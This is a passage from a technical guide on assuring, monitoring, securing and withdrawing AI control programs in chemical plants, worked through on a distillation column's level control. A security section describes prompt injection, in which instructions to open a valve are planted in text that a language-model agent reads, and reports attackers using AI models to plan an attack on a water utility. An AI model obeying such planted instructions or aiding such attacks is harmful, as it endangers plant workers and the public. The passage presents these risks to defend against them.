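Closed-loop control is harder to arrange when data can only flow out of the plant. If the level program runs in a supplier's cloud, measurements have to leave the plant and a setpoint has to come back every minute. A strictly one-way link blocks the returning setpoint, so the program has to run inside the control network. Engineers can still send data out for retraining, then test the new version and install it through the plant's approved procedure. This keeps the supplier from making unannounced changes, but the plant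 has to maintain the computer and install security updates itself.

The agencies also advise companies to log the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. If the level program writes setpoints through an operator's account, investigators cannot tell whether the program or the operator changed the flow. Advisory mode needs a separate record of each recommendation, because the DCS records only the value the operator entered.

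Suppliers have no duties under the guidance, so a company has to put its demands into the contract. The agencies suggest asking for a list of the software's components, a warning if the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice, and control over when AI features are on. They also suggest asking whether the product can work without a continuous internet connection.

### Human control and plants already in closed loop

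The guidance advises companies to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. OT, or operational technology, includes the DCS. The advice to limit such control is weaker than a prohibition, and the guidance also describes how to add human intervention points, such as safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors, where AI actively updates control logic.

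ENEOS Materials had run its column in closed loop for more than three years when the guidance appeared. Its operators supervise the two valves without approving each move. The project did well against the guidance on staged testing and planning for malfunctions. It satisfies the advice on human control only if an operator who can intervene at any time counts as being in the loop.

Read strictly, the advice would require an operator to approve every move, leaving little room for real judgement if the program acts once a minute. A looser reading would require only supervision, but then one operator with an off switch could nominally be in the loop of 20 programs. A company can make the advice more definite by asking whether the operator has enough time to notice and correct a failure. On the column, as calculated earlier, she has about half an hour if the program can change the outflow by at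 most 10%, but only about three minutes if it can stop the outflow.

No Japanese or Saudi agency signed the guidance, so it has no official standing at ENEOS Materials or at Aramco's Fadhili plant. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security did sign it. Evonik Oxeno is developing a way to send model recommendations automatically to the control system of its C4 plants, one of which is in Marl, Germany. The guidance does not forbid this, but the company has to decide which setpoints the models may change without approval and how quickly an operator must be able to take back control of them.

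## Making the case that the system may run

A program can satisfy every applicable rule and still be unfit for a particular column, so someone in the operating company has to decide whether it may run there. An assurance case is a written explanation of why the available evidence justifies that decision, which others can check for mistakes before the program starts.

The lack of such reasoning has held projects back. Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) quotes a plant owner who would entrust only non-critical equipment to AI because nobody had assessed the AI's reliability well enough. The owner added that unimportant equipment might not need maintenance anyway. An AI supplier complained that it was hard to get plant owners to understand how reliable its product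 was.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the program keeps the column's level between 30% and 70% when the inflow rises by 8%". Evidence is a record that someone can check, such as the level trend from a test with that rise. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that engineers ran the test on this column with the software version awaiting approval.

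Project teams often leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim because it seems obvious to them. For example, a simulator test supports a claim about the column only if the simulator responds as the column does, which also needs evidence.

The main claim should name the system, its use, the conditions and the risk the company is prepared to accept. Smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence. The company, its operators and an outside assessor can all use the same case, but for different decisions.

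| | What they decide | Questions to ask | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Whether to accept the remaining risk | What is the worst the program can do within its limits? Is the risk higher than with the ordinary controller? | Hazard study, expected demands on the SIS, measured baseline |
| Operators | Whether they can run the column with the program and without it | When should I distrust it? How long do I have if it fails? May I switch it off without asking? | Timed drills, tests of the off switch, reasons for past rejections |
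| Outside assessor | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Which results point the other way? What did the team not test, and why? | Raw results including failed runs, version records, interviews with staff |

The Liaison Council has operators formally review the system's purpose and requirements before design begins, and its overall quality at the acceptance inspection. Quality-assurance staff may need some independence from the developers. If a regulator asks how the team applied the guideline, the plant owner must explain.

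### Adding AI causes to a hazard study

Most process plants already have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of operators and engineers goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to each flow, pressure or temperature. For every deviation that could matter, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing protection.

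The team can include an AI program by treating each of its outputs as another quantity that might deviate. If the program can write one flow setpoint within fixed limits, the team can assume that any value within those limits may occur at any time and work out the consequence, without predicting what a neural network will do.

The analysis must still identify causes, because the fault that causes a problem may also disable the protection against it. The table shows this analysis for the column's bottom level, which starts in the middle of its band with an inflow and outflow of 1.00 m³/min. Under the earlier limits, the outflow must stay within 10% of the value estimated from the feed rate and can change by only 0.01 m³/min each minute.

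| Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | A flawed reward leads the program to cut the outflow when it should not | The level reaches its upper limit in about 35 minutes | Does the high-level alarm use a different sensor? |
| Late action | An overloaded server delays the response to an 8% rise in inflow by ten minutes | The level rises 27 cm before the program responds | Does the program switch itself off after a missed deadline? |
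| Stale input | The feed reading freezes and the inflow rises to 1.20 | The outflow cannot exceed 1.10, and the level reaches its upper limit in about 25 minutes | Does anything check the age of the feed reading? |
| Unfamiliar state | The column floods, and only 0.80 reaches the base | The outflow cannot fall below 0.90, and the level reaches its lower limit in about 25 minutes | Can software recognise flooding without the program? |

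In the last two rows, the program may be computing the right response. When the feed reading is frozen, it can still detect the rising level, but the limit stops it from raising the outflow far enough. A check that switches the program off at unusual feed rates would not help, because it uses the same frozen reading. A team that recorded only "AI failure" as the cause would probably miss this.

HAZOP usually considers one deviation at a time, which suits a program with one output. If a program adjusts steam, reflux and product flows together, the team should also consider combinations, such as more steam with less reflux. The number of combinations grows quickly, so simulation can help find the ones worth discussing. The team also needs someone who knows how the supplier trained the program, or it may not think of causes such as training data that leaves out a season.

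### Japan's guideline for AI in plants

Japan's industry and labour ministries and its Fire and Disaster Management Agency published the guideline in November 2020 and revised it the following March. The agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the main changes, including a clearer connection to HAZOP and seven examples of completed assessments. The agency calls its notice (2021) advice to local authorities, so the guideline does not bind plants.

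There appears to be no later edition of the 2021 text, but a company should check with the ministries before relying on it. Japan has continued to revise its general guidance on AI. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies lists version 1.2 of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, issued on 31 March 2026.

The guideline covers only software components built with machine learning. Hardware faults, cyber security, ordinary software and operating procedures need separate assessments. A company also has to reassess a component for each plant that uses it.

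The assessment covers three kinds of quality. Two of them, quality in use and external quality, include requirements for avoiding risk and for performance. Quality in use describes what the whole system should achieve for its users, such as keeping the column's level within its band. External quality describes what the learned component must do to make that possible, such as keeping its flow commands within a safe range.

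Internal quality concerns how the developers built the component and how they will maintain it. Its eight parts are requirements analysis, coverage of risky cases, coverage of the data, balance of the data, correctness of the trained model, the model's stability on new inputs, reliability of the underlying software, and maintenance in service.

Coverage and balance can conflict. If the level sensor freezes for one hour in a year, only 60 of 525,600 one-minute records show a freeze. Developers who want the program to handle freezes need many more examples, but adding them makes freezes far more common in the data than in the plant. The Liaison Council leaves the developers to find a suitable compromise.

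### How an operator's role changes the required level

The required level for avoiding risk can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, depending on how much harm a wrong output could do and whether a person can prevent that harm. A company can use the following table for a simple assessment. The table leaves out indirect losses and groups of casualties, which a company can also count under the guideline.

| Worst expected harm | Output goes directly to the plant | A person confirms the program's decision | The program only informs a person, who decides |
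|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Other injuries needing medical attention, or damage of at least ¥10 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| A scratch, or damage below ¥10 million | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, if the people at risk can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
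| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Full assessment" means the company must either work out which safety integrity level (SIL) the component needs or change the design. The guideline forbids giving machine learning a safety function of SIL 2 or higher. This reflects international discussion up to March 2021, three years before ISO/IEC TR 5469 was published.

Suppose an independent trip prevents injuries on the column, but a bad outflow could still spoil ¥3 million of product. If the program only informs the operator, the required level is 0.1. If its output goes directly to the plant, the company needs a full assessment. If that assessment finds that the component needs no SIL, the guideline sets the level at 0.2. Removing the operator's decision therefore raises the requirement, even though the possible damage is the same.

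Level 0.1 requires the first of three levels of internal quality, at which developers have to investigate and record the main causes of poor quality. Level 0.2 requires the second, at which they have to analyse the risks with a certain level of engineering completeness, including their effect on the whole system. Performance has its own scale from 0 to 2, and whichever scale sets the stricter requirement determines the level of internal quality needed.

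The company can sometimes lower the required level by one step, such as from 0.2 to 0.1, if separate software or hardware constantly monitors and corrects the component. That monitor must itself follow functional-safety methods. The reduction does not apply where the table calls for a full assessment, so the column program in the example would stay at 0.2.

The company should claim the lower level only if the operator has time to check each recommendation. A reviewer should ask for the number of recommendations, the time spent on each, and the results of drills with deliberately bad advice.

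### Direct control at ENEOS and advice at JSR

Two of the seven published examples concern programs that optimise plant operation. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes one from the refiner ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, and another from Yokogawa and JSR.

| | ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Yokogawa and JSR |
|---|---|---|
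| Where the output goes | Directly to the plant | To an operator, who judges it |
| Learning method | Supervised learning from past process data | Reinforcement learning on a simulator |
| Test data | Process data | A year of data from the real equipment |
| Requirements for avoiding risk | Commands stay in a safe range, and the program signals unfamiliar conditions | Recommendations stay in a safe range and remain stable under varied conditions |
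| Requirements for performance | Fewer alarms, with production and energy efficiency measured in money | Better energy efficiency than before |

The summary omits the required levels for avoiding risk. A footnote in the guideline shows that ENEOS and Preferred Networks chose the highest performance level for their production and energy target.

ENEOS has since reported closed-loop operation at its Kawasaki refinery. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023), the two companies had run a butadiene extraction unit continuously with their AI since January 2023. ENEOS (2023) describes a program that monitors 13 important operating factors and moves nine valves at once. A second application, on a crude distillation unit, monitors 930 sensors and controls 24 key factors, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant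 operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The 2021 summary does not name its unit, so these later results may concern a different system from the one it describes.

The signal for unfamiliar conditions is the most useful idea in the ENEOS record. The program must rarely treat unfamiliar conditions as familiar, though the summary gives no figure. Suppose a column is in unfamiliar conditions 2% of the time, and the signal misses 5% of that time. The program then runs in unfamiliar conditions without warning for nearly nine hours a year. If the signal also goes off during 1% of the time in familiar conditions, it gives about 86 hours of false warnings a year.

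The miss rate is hard to measure because developers have few examples of conditions they have not seen. One way to estimate it is to train a version without the summer data, then check whether that version flags summer data as unfamiliar. This tests only one kind of change, so the developers should repeat it with other data removed, such as data from the heaviest feeds.

### Evidence to add before closing the loop

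The JSR program's developers would need more evidence than the 2021 record describes before the program could write directly to the plant. JSR later put a distillation column at Yokkaichi under closed-loop control, in the trial described earlier.

The first addition for autonomous control is a new hazard study, because in the old one, engineers could assume that an operator would reject an absurd recommendation. Without an operator, software outside the learned program has to enforce the safe range. Engineers should test that software with bad commands and bad measurements.

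The developers also need a signal that flags unfamiliar conditions, and they need to measure how often it misses them. Even without a signal, an experienced operator might distrust the system's advice during a storm or after an equipment change. In closed loop, the program has to detect such conditions itself or hand control back for some other reason.

The year of plant data cannot show how the plant would respond to the program, so the developers must also show that the simulator matches the plant and then run a limited closed-loop trial. The Liaison Council requires full verification of any simulator used to produce data. It also requires testing before operation, even for programs that learn by trial and error.

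The case should also cover the recommendations that operators rejected in advisory mode. Engineers have to show that the program can hand over to the ordinary controller during an upset, and that operators notice when it does.

### A one-page case for the level program

The draft below argues for closed-loop control of the column's bottom level. The evidence is invented, but the draft resembles what a hurried project team might write. Its main claim is that "the level program is acceptably safe to control the column in closed loop whenever the column is running."

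| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. From the middle of the band, a program error leaves at least 25 minutes before the level reaches a limit | The DCS keeps the outflow within 10% of the estimated flow | DCS settings, hazard study, 200 out-of-range commands blocked |
| 2. The ordinary controller takes over safely if the level signal fails | Separate software compares the level reading with the flows | 300 simulated sensor freezes and 60 disconnections on the plant, all successful |
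| 3. The program controls the level reliably | It has worked elsewhere, and the supplier has validated its model | Four years without failure at another plant, a supplier's certificate of 99% accuracy |
| 4. Operators will catch any remaining errors | They know the program and trust it | Six months of advisory use, with 99% of recommendations accepted and 90% of operators reporting trust |
| 5. The program does not weaken the SIS | The SIS has separate sensors, and the program cannot write to it | Network review, wiring inspection, hazard study |

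Claims 1 and 2 are the strongest because they do not depend on how the program makes decisions. The same limits and handover would protect the column from a different program. Some of the evidence for the other claims concerns another plant, situation or question, so those claims are less well supported than they appear in the table.

The evidence from four years of operation comes from another plant, where the base of the column has a cross-section of 9 m². This column's base has only 3 m². If the program sets the outflow 0.1 m³ a minute too low for 45 minutes, the level here rises by 1.5 m and crosses the upper limit. At the other plant, the same error raises the level by only 0.5 m and would go unrecorded.

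The record can still support a narrower claim, for example that the software rarely crashes on that type of server. To use the record as evidence for level control, the team would have to recalculate the past errors for the smaller base and show that the feeds, sensors and settings were similar.

**Untested start-up.** The main claim covers all operation, but the tests covered only steady feed. Suppose that during start-up the feed meter reading implies a bottom flow of 0.50 m³ a minute, but only 0.30 reaches the base because the trays are still filling. The lower limit on the outflow is then 0.45, which forces more liquid out of the base than enters it. The level falls by 5 cm a minute and reaches its lower limit in 20 minutes, so claim 1 is false during start-up.

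The team could develop and test a different limit for start-up, but it would be simpler to restrict the main claim to steady running and lock the program out at other times. That lock then needs its own tests, including one of a start-up that stops halfway and resumes.

**A supplier's secret model.** The model's certificate gives an accuracy of 99% without specifying which quantity was measured or under what conditions. If it means that 1% of one-minute outputs are wrong, there could be 5,256 wrong outputs a year. These might be scattered harmlessly or all occur during the few upsets when the level matters most.

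A supplier may have good commercial reasons to protect its training method, so the company can ask it to show the details to an independent assessor under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier refuses, the company can still test the program's behaviour and rely on limits that would work with any program. The company should then give the certificate no weight, and accept a narrower operating envelope because nobody outside the supplier can check what the training data covered.

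The survey shows whether operators trust the program, not whether it is reliable. They may trust it because it works well, or because they have not yet seen it fail. The acceptance rate does not distinguish between these reasons either.

If operators reject 30 of 40 deliberately wrong recommendations in a drill, they have caught three-quarters of the errors. That result is useful but far from enough to support claim 4. The drill also tests the wrong task, because nobody approves each move in closed loop. The team needs drills in which operators supervise the running program, notice a slow fault and take over before the level reaches a limit.

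After these changes, the company could approve a narrower claim: "For three months, this version may control the bottom-product flow within its tested limits, during steady running with the feed between 80% and 105% of design. If it fails, the limits, the ordinary controller and the operators can keep the level within its band." Engineers can gather the evidence for that claim before and during a short trial. To support a claim of at most one failure a year, they would need about three years of failure-free running.

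### Questions for the supplier

Most of the missing evidence in the draft would have to come from the supplier. A company should put these questions before it signs a contract, while the supplier still has a reason to answer them:

- Which version produced these results, and how can we confirm that we have received the same one?
- Which feeds, seasons and operating modes did the training data cover, and which did you keep for testing?
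- How does the program recognise unfamiliar conditions, and how often did it miss them in tests?
- What does it do when each input freezes, drifts or arrives late?
- How many training runs did you discard, and what went wrong in them?
- At how many plants have customers switched the program off or returned to advisory mode, and why?
- What controller did you compare it with, and had anyone recently tuned that controller?
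- Which details will you show to our assessor, even if you will not show them to us?

A good answer includes a named test and its results. The claim that a model has learned from thousands of scenarios does not show whether any of them included a frozen feed meter. A supplier that says it has never had a failure at any plant should be able to explain how it looked for them. If the case depends on the answers, they should go into the contract.

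### Objections to assurance cases

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to run, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The level program's reviewers could make the same assumption because of the four years at another plant.

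Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but improving them. He wanted them to be shorter and written mostly by the organisation that uses the equipment. A company can also appoint someone to argue against approval, and require the case to list every result that counts against it. The appointment works only if that person has enough time and can delay the project. An assessor who depends on the supplier for their next contract is a poor choice for the role.

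Another objection is that a tidy structure can hide a weak conclusion. Suppose the main claim depends on five smaller claims, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is 77%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the errors are related. These percentages are judgements, so multiplying them does not produce a measured probability. The calculation is still useful for finding the claim that most needs better evidence.

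Two competent assessors may also disagree about whether the same evidence is enough. A fixed checklist gives more consistent answers and is easier for a regulator to enforce. The Japanese guideline partly follows that approach, with set levels and requirements. But no one writing a checklist can anticipate that a limit on the outflow will drain this particular column during start-up. A company can use the checklist to confirm it has covered the usual subjects, and the case to explain why the results are sufficient for its own plant.

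Assurance cases take time that engineers could spend on testing or repairs, and major accidents are too rare for a company to measure whether these cases prevent them. The effort should depend on the possible harm. For a program that can only make a tank level less steady, one page and an hour with a sceptical colleague may be enough. If an error could injure someone, the company should expect the case to change the design, the limits or the tests. A long case that changes none of them probably only describes decisions the team had already made.

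## Keeping the system fit, and withdrawing it

An approval covers one version of the program on the column as it was during the tests. Afterwards the plant, the software and the way operators work change, so a program that was fit to run in March may be unfit by October even if no one has made a mistake.

### What changes after release

Each kind of change leaves a trace in the data, but some traces are easy to confuse with others.

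| Change | How it shows in the data | What engineers may mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling of the reboiler | Over weeks, the steam valve opens further for the same boiling rate | A drifting steam meter |
| Ageing catalyst in a reactor upstream | The reactor needs a higher temperature, or more unreacted material reaches the column | A new feed |
| New feed | Tray temperatures and product flows shift within hours | A faulty analyser |
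| Replaced sensor | One reading jumps on the day of the work and related readings do not | A real change in the process |
| Maintenance shutdown | Several prediction errors jump at the restart | A badly refitted instrument |
| Software update | Commands or calculation times change while the measurements look normal | A new feed |
| Operators' habits | Overrides cluster on one shift or before one kind of event | A fault that occurs only at night |

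An improvement in the plant can cause as much trouble as a decline. A model may have adapted to a reboiler that has lost 30% of its heat-transfer coefficient. Once a crew cleans the tubes, the same temperature difference delivers 43% more heat, and an optimiser that still uses the old coefficient could flood the column on the first day back.

Changes in operators' habits are the hardest to see. Suppose operators notice that the program handles large feed changes badly and start making them in small steps. The level then looks steadier, but each change of production rate takes two hours longer. Only a conversation with the operators, or a record of how long rate changes take, would reveal the delay.

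### What to record and review

Engineers should review the program's prediction error, its benefit, the time it spends at its limits, and the number of overrides, fallbacks and trip demands. They should do this weekly at first, then monthly once the figures settle.

If the software keeps refitting the model, prediction error can stay small while the reboiler fouls, because the estimated heat-transfer coefficient falls with the fouling. Engineers should therefore plot the fitted parameters as well. The time a variable spends at its limits is a useful second check. If the share of time the outflow spends at the edge of its permitted range rises from its usual 1% to 6%, either the disturbances have grown or the flow estimate is inaccurate.

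Counts of overrides and fallbacks are only meaningful per hour of running. Two overrides in a week when the program ran for 40 hours is a worse rate than four in a week when it ran for all 168. Small counts also vary by chance. If operators override the program four times a month on average, a month with nine or more overrides will occur about once in four years even if nothing has changed. Demands on the trip are rarer still, so the review should also cover near misses.

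The benefit needs a baseline that ages with the plant. Steam use from the year before the project stops being a fair comparison once the feed or the reboiler has changed. The company can instead run the ordinary controller for one day in every fortnight, on dates fixed in advance so that nobody picks the easy days. With the 4% daily variation in steam use assumed earlier, 26 such days a year give the measured saving a standard error of

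4% × √(1/26 + 1/339) = 0.8%

That is enough to confirm a saving of 2%. The plant loses the saving on those 26 days, which is about 0.14% of the year's steam.

### Detecting slow drift with a cumulative sum

Drift is a small error that persists. A chart that raises an alarm only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal, known as a Shewhart chart, is slow to detect it. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the errors, so small ones in the same direction build on each other:

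y = (predicted − measured) / σ

C⁺ = max(0, C⁺_previous + y − k)

C⁻ = max(0, C⁻_previous − y − k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in normal running. Subtracting the slack k each time keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating, and engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to catch. An alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the model predicts a tray temperature 15 minutes ahead with a σ of 0.2 °C, and engineers choose k = 0.5 and h = 5. The reboiler then loses some of its performance, and the tray runs slightly colder than predicted:

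| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (°C) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| y | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| C⁺ | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at the ninth sample, after two and a quarter hours. No single error reached 0.6 °C, so the Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm. The errors since the sum was last zero average 0.24 °C, which is an estimate of the size of the shift.

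The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* tabulates how many samples each chart takes on average. At one sample every 15 minutes, its figures become:

| Shift in the average error | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start | Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 samples, or 4.8 days | 4.5 days | 3.9 days |
| 0.5 σ | 9.5 hours | 7.2 hours | 39 hours |
| 1 σ | 10.4 samples, or 2.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 hours |
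| 3 σ | 39 minutes | 23 minutes | 30 minutes |

A head start means beginning each sum at h/2 instead of zero. It suits the first days after a restart or an update, when a fault is more likely than usual. The Shewhart chart detects large jumps faster than the plain CUSUM, so plants often run both.

One false alarm every five days is tolerable for one variable, but ten such charts would produce two a day. Raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the interval between false alarms on each chart to about 13 days and delays detection of a one-σ shift by only half an hour. Fouling takes months, so it doesn't need such fast detection. A chart of daily averages with the original settings would give a false alarm about once in 15 months and still detect a one-σ shift in the daily average within about ten days.

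### Detecting a single unfamiliar state

A column can also enter a state the program has never met while the model is as accurate as ever for familiar ones. Checking each measurement against its usual range may miss this, because the combination can be strange even when every value is ordinary. Hotelling's T² measures how far a set of readings x lies from the average x̄, allowing for how the readings normally move together:

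T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

S is the covariance matrix from normal running. Suppose feed and steam usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, T² is 2.4. If feed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and steam is 1.5 below, T² is 45. For two normally distributed variables, T² exceeds 13.8 only once in 1,000 samples, so the second state is clearly unfamiliar.

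The two alarms call for different responses. After a high T², the program should hand over control at once and may resume when the column returns to familiar conditions. Slow drift usually leaves engineers time to look for the cause before they repair a sensor, clean equipment or retrain the model. Engineers cannot tell the two cases apart from a CUSUM alarm alone, because a single error of six standard deviations pushes the sum past 5. If the errors disappear when T² returns to normal, the model has probably not drifted.

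The T² check is worth keeping even though suppliers sometimes suggest that learned policies can cope with unfamiliar conditions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* says the plant's agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training, but it describes no test of this.

### Why plant data cause extra false alarms

The run lengths in the table assume that each error is independent of the last. This is seldom true of plant data, because a column that is slightly warm now will probably still be slightly warm in 15 minutes. Chance errors therefore tend to have the same sign several times in a row, and a CUSUM cannot distinguish this pattern from drift.

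Ten consecutive errors push the sum from zero past 5 if they total more than 10 standard deviations. For independent errors, the chance of this is 0.08%. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, the chance is 2.5%, about 30 times as high. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* shows the same problem on a Shewhart chart of 100 observations from a chemical process, where the control limits seem too tight. Autocorrelation also affects the T² chart. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart* (Vanhatalo and Kulahci, 2014) lists frequent sampling and process dynamics among the causes of autocorrelation.

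The forecast horizon can make errors correlated even if the model is perfect. For example, successive errors of a one-hour forecast sampled every 15 minutes share most of the same disturbances. Predicting only one sample ahead avoids this. Engineers can also sample less often, or model the correlation and chart what remains. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* proposes a centre line that follows a weighted average of recent data. Used alone, this would be a poor way to detect fouling because the line could follow the drift it should reveal, so the method allows for extra tests. The simplest safeguard is to run the chart on several months of good plant data and raise the alarm threshold h until false alarms are rare enough.

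### Managing changes and retraining

Plants already review changes to pipes and trips before making them. For a control program, reviewers should first ask whether the change affects anything the assurance case relied on. The table applies this question to the column.

| Change | Review | Where testing restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical replacement for a sensor | Check the reading and its scaling | No new stage, but a CUSUM with a head start |
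| Sensor with a different range or position | New review | Replay, then shadow mode |
| Reboiler cleaned during a shutdown | Check the model against the clean column | Shadow mode until the errors are normal |
| Feed outside the tested range | New review of the operating envelope | Model validation, then the simulator |
| Security update to the server | Check timing and outputs on a spare computer | Replay, then a short spell in shadow mode |
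| Retrained model or new language-model version | New review | Simulator |
| Wider limits or another setpoint to write | New hazard study | Simulator |

The review works only if someone triggers it. A technician who recalibrates an analyser may not know that a program reads it. If the maintenance system marks every instrument that a program reads, the work order can include a warning to the control engineer.

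When drift appears, engineers should check the sensor first, then the equipment and the feed, and retrain the model only if it is out of date. If they retrain it when a thermometer has started to read 1 °C low, the model will learn the false reading and the alarm will stop. Data recorded while the program was in control also reflect its own control actions, which raises the problem of cause and effect described earlier.

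CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new plant data, but also validating them in simulation before use. A company can do both by collecting data continuously and releasing new versions a few times a year. While the old version controls the column, the new one can run in shadow mode on the same measurements. If their commands differ by more than 2% in 0.3% of the minutes in a year, engineers have about 1,600 minutes of data to examine. This comparison finds unintended changes with little effort, but it does not replace the later test stages.

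To restore an old version, engineers need its limits, input scaling, software libraries and list of instruments as well as the model file, and some of these must match the plant as it is now. Suppose the column's level instrument once covered 5 m, so that the 70% limit stood at 3.5 m, and technicians have since fitted one that covers 6 m. A level of 3.5 m now reads 58%. A restored version with the old scaling would treat the column as well inside its band when the level had already reached the limit. Each stored version therefore needs a record of the plant configuration it fits, and someone should practise restoring it.

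### Securing connections that can write to the plant

An intruder who can send commands to a plant's control system can damage the plant without AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system. The intruder switched valves to manual and held them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Such commands are easy to send, but few attackers know which valve positions will break the machine.

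A language-model agent may hold both permission to write setpoints and a knowledge graph of pumps, interlocks and safe operating states, which gives attackers two reasons to target it. Someone who steals the graph gains much of the process knowledge that attackers usually lack, so the company should protect the graph as carefully as the write permission.

Attackers have also begun to use AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude and GPT models to plan their attack. Claude identified a gateway near the control system as a potentially critical target, according to an analysis by the security firm Dragos reported in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The attempt to get through failed. The attackers seemed to have no previous experience of targeting control systems, according to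 Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that US agencies have since warned of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens controllers and advised owners to isolate controllers from the internet.

Such attacks rarely reach the machinery. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes a security supplier's count of 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. But a write connection removes one obstacle, so the company should decide what an intruder could do with it. If the DCS enforces the limits on the column's outflow, an intruder who takes over the level program's server still needs about 35 minutes to push the level out of its band. If the limits are on the same server, the intruder can delete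 them and stop the outflow.

Supplier access needs the same scrutiny. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes a 2024 attack in Muleshoe, Texas, in which attackers guessed the password of a vendor-run control screen and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. A supplier who logs in to retrain a model should have an account that opens for one job and closes afterwards, with no write access to the plant.

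A language-model agent with network access gives intruders another way into the plant, because it takes in instructions and information as the same kind of text. In an attack known as prompt injection, an intruder can put an instruction to open a valve in a web page, an email or a manual that the agent reads, without needing a password for the plant. In a safer design, the agent that reads outside text may only propose actions, and a small conventional program without internet access checks each proposal against the list of permitted actions before writing anything to the control system. Actions that could do serious harm also need an operator's approval.

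Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, draw on interviews with 18 practitioners to suggest as a general principle that an agent's authority should match the organisation's ability to contain, trace and oversee it. Their study covers software engineering, and nobody has yet tested this hypothesis quantitatively. For a plant, it is at least a reason to refuse write access to an agent whose actions nobody can reconstruct.

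### When to withdraw the program

The company should set withdrawal criteria before release, when nobody yet has a bad quarter to explain. For the level program they might be:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Level reading and flows disagree by 0.5 m, or the log shows a command nobody can account for | Switch off at once |
| T² above its limit | Fall back until conditions are familiar again |
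| Confirmed drift with no known cause | Advisory mode until engineers find it |
| A demand on the SIS that the program may have caused | Off until the investigation ends |
| Saving below the cost of upkeep for a year | Withdraw permanently |
| Nobody left who can test or repair it | Withdraw permanently |

Upkeep includes licences, security updates and engineers' time. If the program saves $60,000 a year and costs $40,000 a year to maintain, it is worth keeping. If engineers then retune the ordinary controller and the program's extra saving drops to $30,000, the program is no longer worth keeping, whatever the company paid to develop it.

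If the program's steadier control allowed operators to lower a column's purity target from 99.5% to 99.25%, they have to restore the old target before switching the program off permanently, or the column will make off-specification product. Engineers then remove the program's account and network route, retune the ordinary loop and revise the hazard study. They should keep the program's last version and its logs in case investigators need them later.

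### A fallback drill

The fallback can drift too. A controller that engineers tuned for a clean reboiler and the old feed may perform poorly after two years on standby. Short tests of the handover do not show this, so the company also needs a longer drill, perhaps four times a year:

1. On a steady feed, with an engineer present, the shift team shuts down the program's server, including any displays that depend on it.
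2. The ordinary controller runs the column for a full shift, through at least one planned feed change.
3. For one hour of that shift, an operator controls the level by hand.
4. Engineers restore the program from its backup and compare its outputs with the column in shadow mode.
5. The team returns control to the program and records the times, the largest level deviation and anything that surprised them.

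The drill can take place on one of the fortnightly baseline days, so that little extra production is lost. It should include the switch in both directions. Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, found mode confusion in four of 30 US process accidents and say it arises in the transitions between manual and automatic control. Hammer notes that US rules require gas-pipeline companies to practise a fallback to manual operation. When intruders reached a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand.

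### The public record of failures

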